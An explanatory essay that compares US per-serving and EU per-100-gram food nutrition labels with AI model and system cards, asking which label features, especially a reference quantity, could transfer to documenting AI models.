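# Food nutrition labels as a template for AI model cards: which fields transfer, and what "per serving" or "per 100 units" could mean for a model

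## Food labels, model cards and the idea of a reference quantity

A nutrition label on packaged food lists how much energy, fat, sugar, protein and salt the food contains. The law sets which nutrients appear and how the label looks. Every figure refers to a stated quantity of food, which is one serving in the United States and 100 grams or 100 millilitres in the European Union. A model card is a looser counterpart for artificial intelligence (AI), a structured document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, data, test results and limits. Model cards date from 2018, and people have compared AI documentation to nutrition labels for about as long.

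Food labels are an appealing template for model cards because they let shoppers compare two products by a single number, which buyers of AI mostly cannot do with two models. Much of that depends on the reference quantity, the fixed amount for which a label states its values. Food can be measured by weight, but a model has no obvious equivalent, since it may answer a single question or run for days as an agent, planning and carrying out a task on its own. How much of the food label's design can transfer to model cards depends largely on whether someone can construct a reference quantity for models.

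### Model cards and system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, usually cited as 2019 after its January conference publication), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues asked developers to publish a one- or two-page record with every trained model they release. They were concerned about systems whose faults appeared only in use, such as commercial face recognition that made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

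The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Most of the novelty was in the quantitative analyses, where Mitchell and colleagues wanted separate results for each relevant group of people and for combinations such as older men or younger women. Their sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gives four error rates with confidence intervals. It shows that the program's reports of a smile are wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

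Rates like these have an obvious denominator. The smile detector gives one answer per photograph, so the photograph is the natural unit. General-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants, can be used for many unrelated tasks and have no equally obvious unit.

Mitchell and colleagues also wrote that their list of sections was "not intended to be complete or exhaustive" and that developers could tailor it. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, and they accepted that a card depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

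That caution looks justified. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and counted 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 headings. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of an accountability report by the US telecommunications agency, compares individual cards and finds that their content is just as uneven. Meta's card for LLaMA broke down the training data by source, including 4.5% from the code site GitHub, but for LLaMA 2 the company disclosed little more than a "new mix" of publicly available data. Such differences "frustrate meaningful comparison", in NTIA's words, and readers cannot tell whether a gap reflects a decision by executives or a property of the system.

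The leading developers now mostly publish system cards, which are longer than model cards and are meant to cover the deployed product and its safeguards as well as the model. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most system cards still concentrate on the model and omit things like access controls, logging and rate limits. System cards have also grown longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Bike4Mind's archive page for the document. Yet Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters, the architecture or the training data, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The added length has not made system cards easier to compare, and may well have made comparison harder.

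### The four parts of the food design

Food was once in a similar state. The United States had a nutrition panel before 1990, but TIME recounts how companies in the 1970s and 1980s surrounded it with dubious health claims and figures that were hard to decipher. In 1989 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, complained that consumers had to be "linguists, scientists, and mind readers" to follow many labels. Congress passed the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act the next year. The design that came out of it, and that most people now picture when they hear "nutrition label", has four parts:

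1. A closed list of fields. Every producer states the same nutrients and cannot swap an unflattering one for something else.
2. A reference quantity, to which all the amounts on the panel refer.
3. A fixed layout under space limits. The panel has to fit on a packet, so anything added to it takes room from something else.
4. A legal duty with checks. Producers must publish the figures, and regulators can compare them with the food itself, within set margins of error.

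The reference quantity is the part that makes the arithmetic work. Suppose a 40-gram cereal bar contains 9 grams of sugar and a 150-gram pot of yoghurt contains 18 grams. The pot holds twice as much sugar. Now restate both for the same weight:

$$\text{sugar per 100 g} = \frac{\text{sugar in the package}}{\text{weight of the package in grams}} \times 100$$

The bar comes to 22.5 grams of sugar and the yoghurt to 12, which reverses the order. Restating amounts this way is called normalisation. Both orders are correct. The first helps someone who plans to eat the whole package, while the second shows how sugary the food is.

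Normalisation also requires a common unit. *CGU-ILALab at FoodBench-QA 2026* (2026), a study of how well computer models estimate the nutrients in recipes, instructs a language model to convert cups and spoons into grams (a tablespoon of butter is about 14.2 grams) before giving the nutrients per 100 grams. AI use can be measured in queries, tasks, hours or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes), among other units, but no fixed table converts one into another.

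### What the AI labels borrowed

In *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) took the comparison with food labels most literally. Their label describes a dataset that someone might use to train a model, and it follows the format and typeface rules of the US food panel, including black type on white. They had good reason to imitate the panel, since surveys they cite found that more than 80% of consumers look at it when deciding what to buy or eat. The fields, however, differ from those on the food panel. The prototype has seven modules, ranging from a plain description of the file to a statistical model of its contents, and only the description is compulsory.

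Nothing on the label corresponds to a serving. The demonstration makes the gap visible. It uses a database of payments from drug and device companies to doctors and hospitals, and one module shows that California and New York are more strongly associated with spending than other states. A specialist, Holland and colleagues remark, "would probably normalize for population as the next step". A food label has already taken that step for the reader. (Another module does work with spending per person, so the idea was within reach.)

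Medicine offers a closer example. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) designed a one-page "Model Facts" label for doctors, structured to mirror product information for food, drugs and devices. Their example, for a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, includes the model's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that prove right. Like the smile detector's error rates, this per-alarm figure works because the model does one thing.

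The company labels are closer to an ingredients list. Twilio, which sells messaging and telephone software, launched its "AI Nutrition Facts" in mid-2023. According to IMD's *AI nutrition labels* (2025), none of Twilio's generative AI products can move beyond the pilot stage without a completed label. Twilio's *AI Nutrition Fact Labels* gives the purpose as showing "what's in the box". The label for the company's Console Assistant lists the underlying model, followed by mostly yes-or-no entries on matters such as whether customer data trains the model, whether a human is in the loop and whether guardrails exist. Its only measured quantity is how long the company keeps conversation data, which is 30 days. The label is useful to customers worried about privacy, but it has no figure that could be expressed per serving or per 100 units.

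NTIA nevertheless reproduced the company's label to show what an AI label might look like. Alongside it, NTIA cites 21 CFR 101.9(d), the paragraph of the food regulation that covers format; the rules on servings are elsewhere in the same regulation. Financial institutions asked for similar fields in a Treasury report quoted by The Washington Times (2024): a standard description, "similar to a nutrition label", of the data behind the AI products they buy and of what happens to the data they submit.

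Two posts on AI labelling borrow the word "serving" from food labels, but neither uses it for a reference quantity in the food-law sense. *Model cards* (2024), from the analytics company SAS, uses a model's "serving size" to mean its intended use, the kind of problem the model is for, which is a useful field but not an amount. *AI Ingredient Labels*, a blog post on matt.sh, includes a mock label that lists the model's parameters and memory under "Amount Per Serving", though neither changes with how much anyone uses the model. The label also lists 20 watt-hours of energy per sample, one of its few figures that could sensibly be stated per serving, but puts it outside that heading.

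Most also left out the legal duty. *A Comprehensive Labeling Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)-Based Medical Devices* (Gerke, 2025) proposes adopting that duty, with standards from the US Food and Drug Administration for "AI Facts" labels and simpler symbols modelled on those on the front of food packages. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, the interviewee prefers prescription drugs as the model and wants someone to validate a label's claims before deployment. Without a duty, disclosure can shrink. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large developers out of 100, reports that the average fell from 58 to 40 in one year. Some of that fall may come from new criteria, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

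The comparison with food labels has persisted despite these gaps. MIT released its own AI Nutrition Label in 2026, and in August of that year *Position* (2026) noted that most AI labels still lack standard schemas. It proposes a label that software can read and compare, which would strengthen the list of fields and the layout. But software would have as much trouble as a person comparing two figures with different denominators.

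### When a per-unit figure informs

Stoyanovich and Lewis (2019), in *Teaching Responsible Data Science*, warn that nutritional labels obscure the more complex aspects of a model to stay visually simple. A per-unit figure obscures more than most entries because it represents a whole range of uses with one number. With food this does little harm. Neither food law nor the writing on AI labels explains why, so the test applied to the cases below is new and based on the properties of food. Under this test, a per-unit figure is informative when the amount measured grows in proportion to the quantity used, one sample resembles another, there is an agreed measuring method, and people know what typical use looks like.

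The first condition is proportionality, because per-unit arithmetic assumes it. Two hundred grams of yoghurt contain twice the sugar of one hundred, so the amount in a quantity $q$ is $x(q) = dq$ and the ratio $x(q)/q$ is always $d$. Add a fixed part $a$ and the ratio becomes $d + a/q$, which changes with $q$. A taxi that charges 4 euros to start and 2 per kilometre costs 6 euros per kilometre on a one-kilometre trip and 2.40 on a ten-kilometre trip, so a "price per kilometre" means little unless the distance is given. Test scores can even fall as effort rises. Two days after publishing its June 2026 card, Anthropic corrected an entry on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business, to say that Claude Fable 5 had done best at "high" effort, not "max". A score divided by effort at one of these settings would therefore not predict the score at the other.

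Food producers can largely assume that one pot is like the next, because they mix, weigh and fill to a recipe. The smile detector's error rate, by contrast, depends on whose face is in the photograph. Sendak and colleagues conclude that when a hospital model moves to a new setting, it needs a new label with results from the local population. General-purpose models receive far more varied requests than any sepsis predictor, and an average over all of them may describe no actual user.

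With an agreed method, two competent laboratories measuring the same yoghurt get nearly the same number. An AI model's score depends on the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the reasoning effort and the scoring rule. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the November 2026 page introducing that model, reports one test of office work twice, as 66.1% on a scoring rubric and as 1785 on the Elo scale, which is based on head-to-head comparisons. Another result in the same table is marked "High effort". Nobody can normalise such results without first establishing what each one measures.

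Even when a per-unit figure is accurate, readers need to know typical use to apply it. Someone who reads that a food has 250 kilocalories per 100 grams still has to know how much of it they will eat, and portions vary a great deal. *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights* (2026) took a base weight for each of 168 foods and a range from a quarter of that weight to four times it. Of the other portion weights that a US food database lists for those foods, 23% fell outside that range. A per-100-gram figure still works for food because the eater can see or weigh the portion. Someone who runs an AI agent overnight sees only the result, so a per-query figure is of little help unless they know roughly how many queries the job took, which could be forty or four thousand.

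## The United States Nutrition Facts label: values per serving

The US label bases its reference quantity, the serving, on typical use. The regulator finds out how much of each food people usually eat at one time, and producers state their figures for roughly that amount. Readers who eat about one serving can use the figures directly. But serving sizes change when eating habits change and are adjusted to fit the product, which causes several of the label's weaknesses.

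### From food surveys to a serving

In the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, Congress required serving sizes to reflect the amount of a food that people customarily eat, given in a suitable household measure such as a cup or a slice. A serving therefore describes how much people usually eat rather than recommending an amount. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote the detailed rules in 1993. When it later revised them, the FDA (2016) acknowledged several studies in which consumers mistook the serving for a recommended amount, and it accepted that this could lead them to eat more.

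The FDA first sets a reference amount for each category of food. It needs a national survey with a large, representative sample that records what people eat under ordinary conditions. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reference amounts customarily consumed per eating occasion*, the agency considers the mean, median and mode of the amounts that people aged four and over eat on one occasion. It counts only the edible part of the food. The amount is also based on the food's main use, so the figure for milk is based on drinking it rather than adding it to cereal. Where survey data are insufficient, the FDA can use other sources, including the serving sizes that manufacturers already use. The reference amounts include 30 grams for cookies, 170 grams for yoghurt, 245 grams for soup and 360 millilitres (12 fluid ounces) for soft drinks.

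Some categories are narrow enough that similar foods have different reference amounts. Ready-to-eat breakfast cereals have three, 15, 40 and 60 grams, depending mostly on how much a cup of the cereal weighs. The labels on puffed rice and dense muesli may therefore give values for quantities that differ fourfold in weight. Shoppers can use these values to compare a bowl of each reasonably well, but they are poorly suited to comparing the cereals gram for gram.

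Each producer then turns the reference amount into a serving of its own product. For foods that come in pieces, the conversion depends on how heavy one piece is. Applied to cookies, with their reference amount of 30 grams, the bands in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) work out like this:

| Weight of one cookie | Share of the reference amount | Serving on the label |
|---|---|---|
| 15 g or less | 50% or less | The whole number of cookies closest to 30 g |
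| Over 15 g, under 20.1 g | Over 50%, under 67% | One or two cookies, as the producer chooses |
| 20.1 g to under 60 g | 67% to under 200% | One cookie |
| 60 g to 90 g | 200% to 300% | The amount closest to 30 g, with a second column for the whole cookie |

Producers of loose foods such as cereal give the serving size as the cup or spoon measure closest to the reference amount. Producers of whole cakes and pizzas give it as a fraction, such as one-eighth of a pizza. On most packages, the weight in grams follows in brackets.

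The bands let producers declare whole cookies instead of fractions such as 1.2, but they make values per serving less comparable. Suppose two bakers use the same dough, with 40 grams of sugar per 100 grams. One makes 11-gram cookies, so a serving is three cookies (33 grams) and the label lists 13 grams of sugar. The other makes 25-gram cookies, so a serving is one cookie and the label lists 10 grams. The larger cookie looks less sugary, although the two are the same food. A column of values per 100 grams, the basis that the European Union requires, would be the same for both. US producers may add this column but don't have to.

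### Ice cream before and after 2016

The FDA based its 1993 reference amounts on surveys from 1977–78 and 1987–88, and American portions had changed by the time it revised those amounts. The agency compared the old amounts with median portions in surveys from 2003 to 2008 and generally changed an amount if the median differed from it by at least 25%. Harvard Health's *What's new with the Nutrition Facts label* (2020) reports that the serving size for ice cream rose from half a cup to two-thirds of a cup, and the serving size for soda rose from 8 ounces to 12.

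A hypothetical ice cream has 300 calories (kilocalories in Europe), 12 grams of saturated fat and 30 grams of sugar per cup. A pint tub holds two cups.

| | Old serving (½ cup) | New serving (⅔ cup) | Whole pint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servings per tub | 4 | 3 | – |
| Calories | 150 | 200 | 600 |
| Saturated fat | 6 g | 8 g | 24 g |
| Total sugars | 15 g | 20 g | 60 g |

The calorie figure rose by a third although the recipe hadn't changed, so someone who compared an old tub with a new one would have wrongly concluded that the ingredients were now more caloric. Updating a reference quantity to follow behaviour makes old and new labels hard to compare, but without updates the quantity stops matching what people do. Eating habits changed slowly enough for the FDA to wait 23 years. People's use of AI models changes much faster, so a serving for AI based on surveys would need revision far more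 often.

The revision also changed the labeling of packages that one person might finish. The FDA reasoned that the size of a container influences how much people eat. A package with less than twice the reference amount now counts as a single serving. A 20-ounce bottle of soda held two and a half of the old 8-ounce servings, so if it contained 65 grams of sugar, its label could show 26. The reference amount is now 12 ounces. The bottle holds only 1.67 times that, so its label must show all 65 grams. Harvard Health lists a 15-ounce can of soup as another package that now counts as one serving. Under the old rules, producers of soups and other foods with large reference amounts could choose between one serving and two if the package held between one and a half and two reference amounts.

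Packages containing two to three times the reference amount need two columns, one for a serving and one for the whole package, because some people finish them at once and others don't. The pint of ice cream just qualifies, since it holds exactly three times the reference amount of two-thirds of a cup. The FDA's *Changes to the Nutrition Facts Label* uses the pint as an example, along with a 24-ounce bottle of soda. The agency had first proposed an upper limit of four times the reference amount. The two-column label is probably the part of the serving rules with the most obvious use for AI, because it shows values for both small and large quantities without treating either as typical.

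Food law is less helpful for products with many uses. If a producer promotes a food for a use that differs in quantity by a factor of two or more from the usual one, such as liquid coffee creamer poured over cereal, the label needs an extra column for that use. Flour, eggs, butter and other foods with many traditional uses are exempt from this requirement. A general-purpose model also has many uses, so the food rules offer no solution to copy here.

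### Percent Daily Value

The 1990 Act also required the FDA to present the information so that readers could understand its "relative significance in the context of a total daily diet". The label does this with percent Daily Value, a second normalisation that divides the amount in a serving by a reference total for the day:

$$\text{percent Daily Value} = \frac{\text{amount in one serving}}{\text{Daily Value}} \times 100$$

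The Daily Value for saturated fat is 20 grams, so the 8 grams in the new ice cream serving are 40% of it. The Daily Value for sodium is 2,300 milligrams, so a serving with 115 milligrams has 5%. The percentages put grams of fat and milligrams of sodium on one scale. Readers can also add up each nutrient's percentages over a day without knowing its Daily Value.

Those totals partly reflect policy choices. Scientific American's *How the Nutrition Facts Label Has Changed Food in the U.S* reports that the FDA almost used 2,350 calories, the average need of Americans aged four and over, as the baseline. Health groups worried that the higher number would encourage overeating. The agency settled on 2,000, partly because officials thought people were less likely to mistake a round number for a personal target.

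For vitamins, the Daily Value is a minimum to reach, while for saturated fat and sodium it is a limit, so whether 40% is desirable depends on the nutrient. Daily Values also depend on who is eating, so 10 grams of added sugar is 20% of the Daily Value for adults but 40% for children aged one to three. Trans fat and total sugars have no Daily Value, so the label gives their amounts in grams without indicating whether they are large.

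An equivalent for models would need someone with the authority to decide how much resource use or harm of a given kind is acceptable in a day or a year. That seems feasible for energy and much harder for wrong answers.

### A fixed layout, even on small packages

Producers also cannot include a nutrient that the regulation doesn't name. The regulation fixes the order of the label too. Servings per container and serving size come directly under the heading, then calories, then the fats, cholesterol, sodium, carbohydrate, fibre, sugars and protein, with vitamin D, calcium, iron and potassium at the bottom.

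The label's type sizes draw the eye to the calorie count first. On a standard panel, the calorie number must be at least 22 points and the word "Calories" at least 16, while most nutrient lines can be as small as 8 and the footnote as small as 6. The regulation lists the headings and names that go in bold and forbids any other highlighting, so a cereal company cannot make its fibre content stand out. The panel is boxed and printed in black or one other colour, on a plain background where practical.

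On small packages, the rules relax the label's format before its content. If the label has less than about three inches of continuous height, the producer can lay out the panel as a wide table. Packages with 40 square inches (about 260 square centimetres) or less of label space can also use abbreviations such as "Sat fat". If a table won't fit, the producer can list the figures as continuous text, which the regulation calls the linear format.

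A producer can leave the Nutrition Facts panel off a package with less than 12 square inches (about 77 square centimetres) of space for labelling, if it prints an address or telephone number where people can ask for the information. The exemption ends if the package or its advertising makes a nutrition claim, so a small packet of sweets labelled "low fat" must carry the full panel. The same condition would suit model cards, since a developer who advertised one test score would then have to publish the full set.

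### How a small serving becomes zero

Producers round the figures before printing them. Fats go to the nearest half gram below 5 grams and to the nearest gram above that, and sugars go to the nearest gram. In both cases the label can show zero if a serving contains less than half a gram. Calories can become zero below five. For a serving of $s$ grams and a food with $d$ grams of fat or sugar per 100 grams, the condition for a zero is

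$$\frac{d \times s}{100} < 0.5, \quad\text{or}\quad d < \frac{50}{s}$$

With a 170-gram serving of yoghurt, only a food with less than about 0.3 grams per 100 grams can show zero, which is harmless. With a 2-gram serving, the limit rises to 25 grams per 100 grams. The foods below are invented, but their servings follow the regulation:

| Food and serving | Content per 100 g | Content per serving | Label shows |
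|---|---|---|---|
| One 16 g cookie | 2 g trans fat | 0.32 g | 0 g |
| Two 16 g cookies | 2 g trans fat | 0.64 g | 0.5 g |
| Powdered creamer, 2 g | 20 g sugars | 0.4 g | 0 g |
| Cooking spray (pure oil), 0.25 g | 100 g fat | 0.25 g | 0 g |

The two cookie rows describe the same cookie. Because it weighs 16 grams, the producer may set the serving at one cookie or two, and that choice determines whether the label shows any trans fat. Six cookies contain nearly 2 grams of trans fat. The creamer is one-fifth sugar. The cooking spray is the extreme case because a serving weighs less than half a gram, so the label can show no fat even if the can contains only fat.

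Rare failures of AI models could disappear in the same way. Suppose a model invents a legal citation once in 5,000 answers. The failure rate is 0.02%, which a table with one decimal place would show as 0.0%. The same rate expressed per 100,000 answers is 20. A label for models would need a reference quantity large enough to keep such failures visible, or a rule against rounding them to zero.

### Testing the figures

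The FDA checks a label by testing 12 packages from one lot, meaning packages of one kind made under near-uniform conditions. Each package comes from a different, randomly chosen shipping case, and the laboratory analyses all 12 as one composite, which evens out differences between them. Unless the regulation names a method, the laboratory normally follows the official methods of AOAC International, an association that publishes standard procedures for chemical analysis.

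How far the result may differ from the label depends on the nutrient:

| Declared nutrient | Composite must contain | If the label shows 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamins, minerals, protein or fibre that the producer added | At least 100% of the declared value | 10 or more |
| The same nutrients where they occur naturally, and total carbohydrate and unsaturated fats | At least 80% | 8 or more |
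| Calories, sugars, total, saturated and trans fat, cholesterol, sodium | At most 120% | 12 or less |

Each limit restricts errors that would make the product look healthier than it is. A food may contain reasonably more vitamins or less sugar than its label states. The strictest limit applies to added nutrients, such as vitamins, because producers decide how much to add, while weather and soil affect how much was already there. For the other two groups, the FDA also allows for the normal variability of the laboratory method.

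Chemical analysis cannot verify every figure on the label. It generally cannot distinguish sugar added to a fruit yoghurt from the fruit's own sugar. For foods that contain both, the regulation therefore requires the producer to keep records that support the added-sugar figure, such as recipes and batch logs, for at least two years, and to show them to the FDA on request. If the producer fails to do so, the food is legally "misbranded", as it would be if its label were false. Similarly, tests on a finished AI model can seldom establish everything in its training data. Food law at least shows that a disclosure can be compulsory and open to inspection even when nobody can verify it from the product alone.

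### The enforcement record

In 1994, the label's first year, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned in *Nutrition Labeling* that laboratories would check relatively few labels. Inspectors would check others by eye, but that cannot confirm the numbers.

The warning proved accurate. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat the label's history as a lesson for AI disclosure laws. They report that 48% of products in a 1994 random sample misstated their vitamin A and C content, and that the FDA and the Department of Agriculture both later gave up random sampling. They also report that the FDA secured only two court injunctions for misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. In their view, the government has in effect delegated food labelling to private companies.

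Their account is a little too bleak. The 48% is the 1994 failure rate for vitamin A and for vitamin C, two of the nutrients that failed most often. GAO's *Food Labeling* (2008) reports that the FDA tested 300 randomly selected products in 1994 and again in 1996. Across all nutrients, 87% of the values fell within the allowable range the first time and 91% the second. By 1996 the failure rate for vitamin C had fallen to 12%, though it was still 47% for vitamin A and 31% for iron. The FDA also used sanctions other than injunctions. Its actions led to 21 court seizures over food labels in fiscal years 1998 to 2007. From 2002 to 2007 it sent 463 warning letters that included labelling violations and refused entry to 15,226 imported product lines with such violations. Many of these cases, however, involved missing information or unauthorised health claims, which an inspector can spot without a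 laboratory.

Oversight was still limited. The number of domestic food firms under the FDA rose from about 51,000 in 2001 to more than 65,000 in 2007, while the number inspected fell from 14,721 to 14,566. One of the two injunctions followed a bakery's 20-year history of noncompliance. The agency tested 1,651 products in laboratories from 2000 to 2006 and found violations in 24%. But inspectors often picked products whose labels already looked wrong, such as a candy bar that listed no fat or sugar, so the share for food in general was probably lower. As of 2008, the FDA had no plans to repeat the random tests.

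About nine in ten values were within tolerance, even though companies ran little risk of punishment. One possible reason is that outsiders, such as competitors, can buy the food and pay a laboratory to check its label. Consumers have no federal right to sue over food labels, as Shen and colleagues point out, but competitors can sue under the law on deceptive marketing. The juice company POM Wonderful used it against Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink. Outsiders can only partly check an AI model. Anyone with access can run a public test on a released model, but only the developer can count failures in users' private conversations.

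### Effects on shoppers and on producers

Even accurate labels might not change what people eat. In *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*, Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2019) searched ten databases for studies published after 1990. They pooled the results with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies. The pool included 60 intervention studies with 111 arms, from 11 countries, according to Medical Xpress' *Front and center* (2018).

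On average, labels cut people's energy intake by 6.6% and their fat intake by 10.6%, and raised vegetable consumption by 13.5%. The World Obesity Federation's *A Meta Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* lists no significant change in sodium, carbohydrate, protein, saturated fat, fruit or whole grains. Most of the studies looked at specific meals or products, so they could miss someone who eats a lighter lunch because of a label and then makes up for it at dinner. The studies cover food labelling in general, so the averages are not estimates for the Nutrition Facts panel alone.

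Simpler labels on the front of the package may have a larger effect. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies*, a modelling study for England, uses effect sizes from an earlier meta-analysis by Song and colleagues. Traffic-light colours reduce the energy people buy in packaged food by 6.5% (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 11.1), and warnings about high levels of a nutrient reduce it by 12.9% (8.0 to 17.9). The modellers assumed that these effects last, because they had no evidence on how the effects change over time.

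Labelling had its largest single effect on producers. Shangguan and colleagues found that it reduced the sodium in products by 8.9% and artificial trans fat by 64.3%, although these estimates rest on only four and three studies respectively. US labels had to list trans fat from January 2006, and *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children* describes substantial reformulation to reduce or remove it. Bad publicity and restaurant restrictions in some cities also put pressure on producers. The rounding rule may have encouraged reformulation too, because a producer who got a serving below half a gram of trans fat could print a zero, although the same rule let some foods that still contained trans fat list none.

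A later systematic review, *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, covers 26 articles on reformulation. Two studies assessed labels that give numbers without judgement, and neither found an effect. All but one of the articles on labels that interpret the numbers, for instance with colours or an endorsement logo, found an effect. Trans fat looks like an exception, since its line on the panel is a bare number. But the review includes only two studies of number-only labels, and a zero needs less interpretation than most numbers.

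Scientific American suggests that reformulation may have been the label's greatest impact, even where consumers weren't reading closely. According to *What is the Likely Impact of the Proposed Food and Drug Administration*, the FDA used pressure on industry to reformulate as one of its arguments for a proposed box on the front of packages. If model labels work the same way, they can be effective without millions of careful readers, as long as they include figures that developers would be embarrassed to print and are able to improve.

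Producers can also respond to label rules in unwanted ways. Shen and colleagues note that more products listed sesame as an ingredient after US law required allergen labeling for it, because companies are less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting sesame than for leaving it out. The FDA itself was uncertain whether the benefits of its two 2016 label rules would exceed their costs. It estimated benefits of between $0.2 billion and about $5 billion a year and costs of between $0.2 billion and $0.8 billion.

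## The European Union nutrition table: values per 100 grams

European Union labels give nutrition values per 100 grams or 100 millilitres for every food. This avoids most of the problems of the US serving, because the figures don't depend on how much people usually eat. But most people eat less than 100 grams of butter at once and drink more than 100 millilitres of cola, so readers have to work out the values for the amount they have.

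### Fields, layout and exemptions

The European Union (2011) requires seven figures on most packaged foods, in this order: energy, fat, saturates (saturated fat), carbohydrate, sugars, protein and salt. Producers may add unsaturated fats, polyols (sweeteners such as xylitol), starch, fibre, and any vitamins and minerals listed in the regulation that the food contains in significant amounts. The table may include nothing else, as in the United States. The EU list is shorter than the US one and has no lines for trans fat, cholesterol or added sugars.

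Three of the seven figures come from fixed formulas. To calculate energy, producers count, for example, 9 kilocalories for each gram of fat and 4 for each gram of protein or carbohydrate. For protein, they multiply the food's nitrogen content by 6.25. For salt, they multiply all the sodium in the food by 2.5, even if it didn't come from salt, because lawmakers thought shoppers would understand "salt" more easily. All seven values are averages, and producers may take them from a laboratory analysis, from the average values of the ingredients or from generally accepted data. A small muesli maker can therefore fill in the table from a recipe, but nobody can calculate an AI model's failure rate from a list of its training data.

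The figures go in a table with the numbers aligned or, if space is short, in a line of text. A lower-case x must be at least 1.2 millimetres high, or 0.9 millimetres if the package's largest surface is under 80 square centimetres. *Can We Trust AI Agents in the Supermarket?* (Berengueres, 2026) points out that such print can be hard to read in a shop, especially on a curved surface or near a fold. If the largest surface is under 25 square centimetres, the producer can leave off the nutrition table. Below 10 square centimetres, the producer can also leave off the list of ingredients, as long as customers can get it some other way.

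Other exemptions depend on the food. They cover unprocessed single-ingredient foods, most alcoholic drinks, and products such as herbs, spices, salt, yeast, tea, vinegar, table-top sweeteners and chewing gum. The stated reason for the exemptions is to spare producers a burden where the food is unprocessed, the package is tiny or people don't buy the food based on its nutrition. The exemptions also happen to cover many foods, such as pepper, for which 100 grams is far more than a person would eat at once.

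Producers can add values per portion if they state the portion size and the number of portions in the package. They can also repeat either energy alone or energy with fat, saturates, sugars and salt on the front of the package. The four nutrients may appear there per portion only, but energy must then appear both per portion and per 100 grams or millilitres.

The international *Guidelines on Nutrition Labelling* (1985), part of the Codex Alimentarius collection of food standards, recommend values per 100 grams or 100 millilitres, or per package if it holds a single portion. Values per serving are optional. In countries that normally use serving sizes, the guidelines (in their 2017 version) allow values per serving alone. Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Texts* describes all such standards as voluntary until countries write them into national law. International standard-setters for food agreed on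 a core list of nutrients but not on a single reference quantity.

### The case for a fixed physical unit

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1169/2011* (2011) gives one reason for the 100-gram basis, which is that it makes products in different package sizes easier to compare. The basis also needs no judgement about how people eat, so nobody has to run a survey, choose between the mean and the median, or revise the quantity when portions grow. This keeps the figures stable over time. The ice cream whose US calorie figure rose by a third in the last revision would have kept the same European figure.

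The other advantage of the 100-gram unit is that producers cannot shrink it. The review *Serving Size and Nutrition Labelling* reports that several countries base their labels on servings but let the serving size vary, and that studies indicate companies may declare small servings to make foods look healthier. It also finds that declared servings tend to be smaller than the reference size for foods with more energy per gram. Australia requires both units, but *Large Variations in Declared Serving Sizes of Packaged Foods in Australia* describes a lack of regulation of the declared serving. *Obesity prevention and personal responsibility* recounts that a 2009 forum hosted by an Australian alliance for preventing chronic disease called for front-of-package labels to use 100 grams or millilitres instead of a serving chosen by the manufacturer. A fixed unit also prevents the zeros that small servings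 can produce, so the label on the US cooking spray would show about 100 grams of fat.

Producers can still change what the 100 grams contain. Adding water to a soup lowers every figure in its table, but someone who wants the same amount of nourishment just eats more soup. A unit such as 1,000 tokens has the same weakness for AI models. If a model makes one error per answer and its developer doubles the length of the answers without adding errors, the error rate per 1,000 tokens halves, but users still encounter one error per answer.

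### When the ranking reverses

The main objection is that people eat such different amounts of different foods that 100 grams can't represent them all. FoodDrinkEurope, the industry's trade association, accepts the 100-gram basis for comparisons but also wants values per portion, because people don't eat most foods in 100-gram amounts. The association has an interest in how its members' products look, but its argument is arithmetically sound.

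Take olive oil and a sugary soft drink. Assume that 100 millilitres of the oil contain 92 grams of fat and that 100 millilitres of the drink contain 10 grams of sugar. With the EU's energy factors, the comparison looks like this:

| | Olive oil | Soft drink |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per 100 ml | 92 × 9 = 828 kcal | 10 × 4 = 40 kcal |
| Assumed portion | 15 ml (one tablespoon) | 500 ml (one bottle) |
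| Energy per portion | 124 kcal | 200 kcal |

Per 100 millilitres, the oil has about 21 times as much energy as the drink. Per portion, the drink has 60% more. In general, if food A has more energy per 100 units than food B, with densities $d_A$ and $d_B$ and portions $s_A$ and $s_B$, the ranking reverses when

$$\frac{s_B}{s_A} > \frac{d_A}{d_B}$$

Here the bottle is 33 times the size of the tablespoon, which exceeds the density ratio of 20.7. A 330-millilitre can is only 22 times the size, so the drink, at 132 kilocalories, has only slightly more energy than the oil. If the cook uses two tablespoons of oil, the oil has more energy than the can by either measure. The per-portion ranking therefore depends on assumptions about how much people consume, which the 100-gram basis was meant to avoid.

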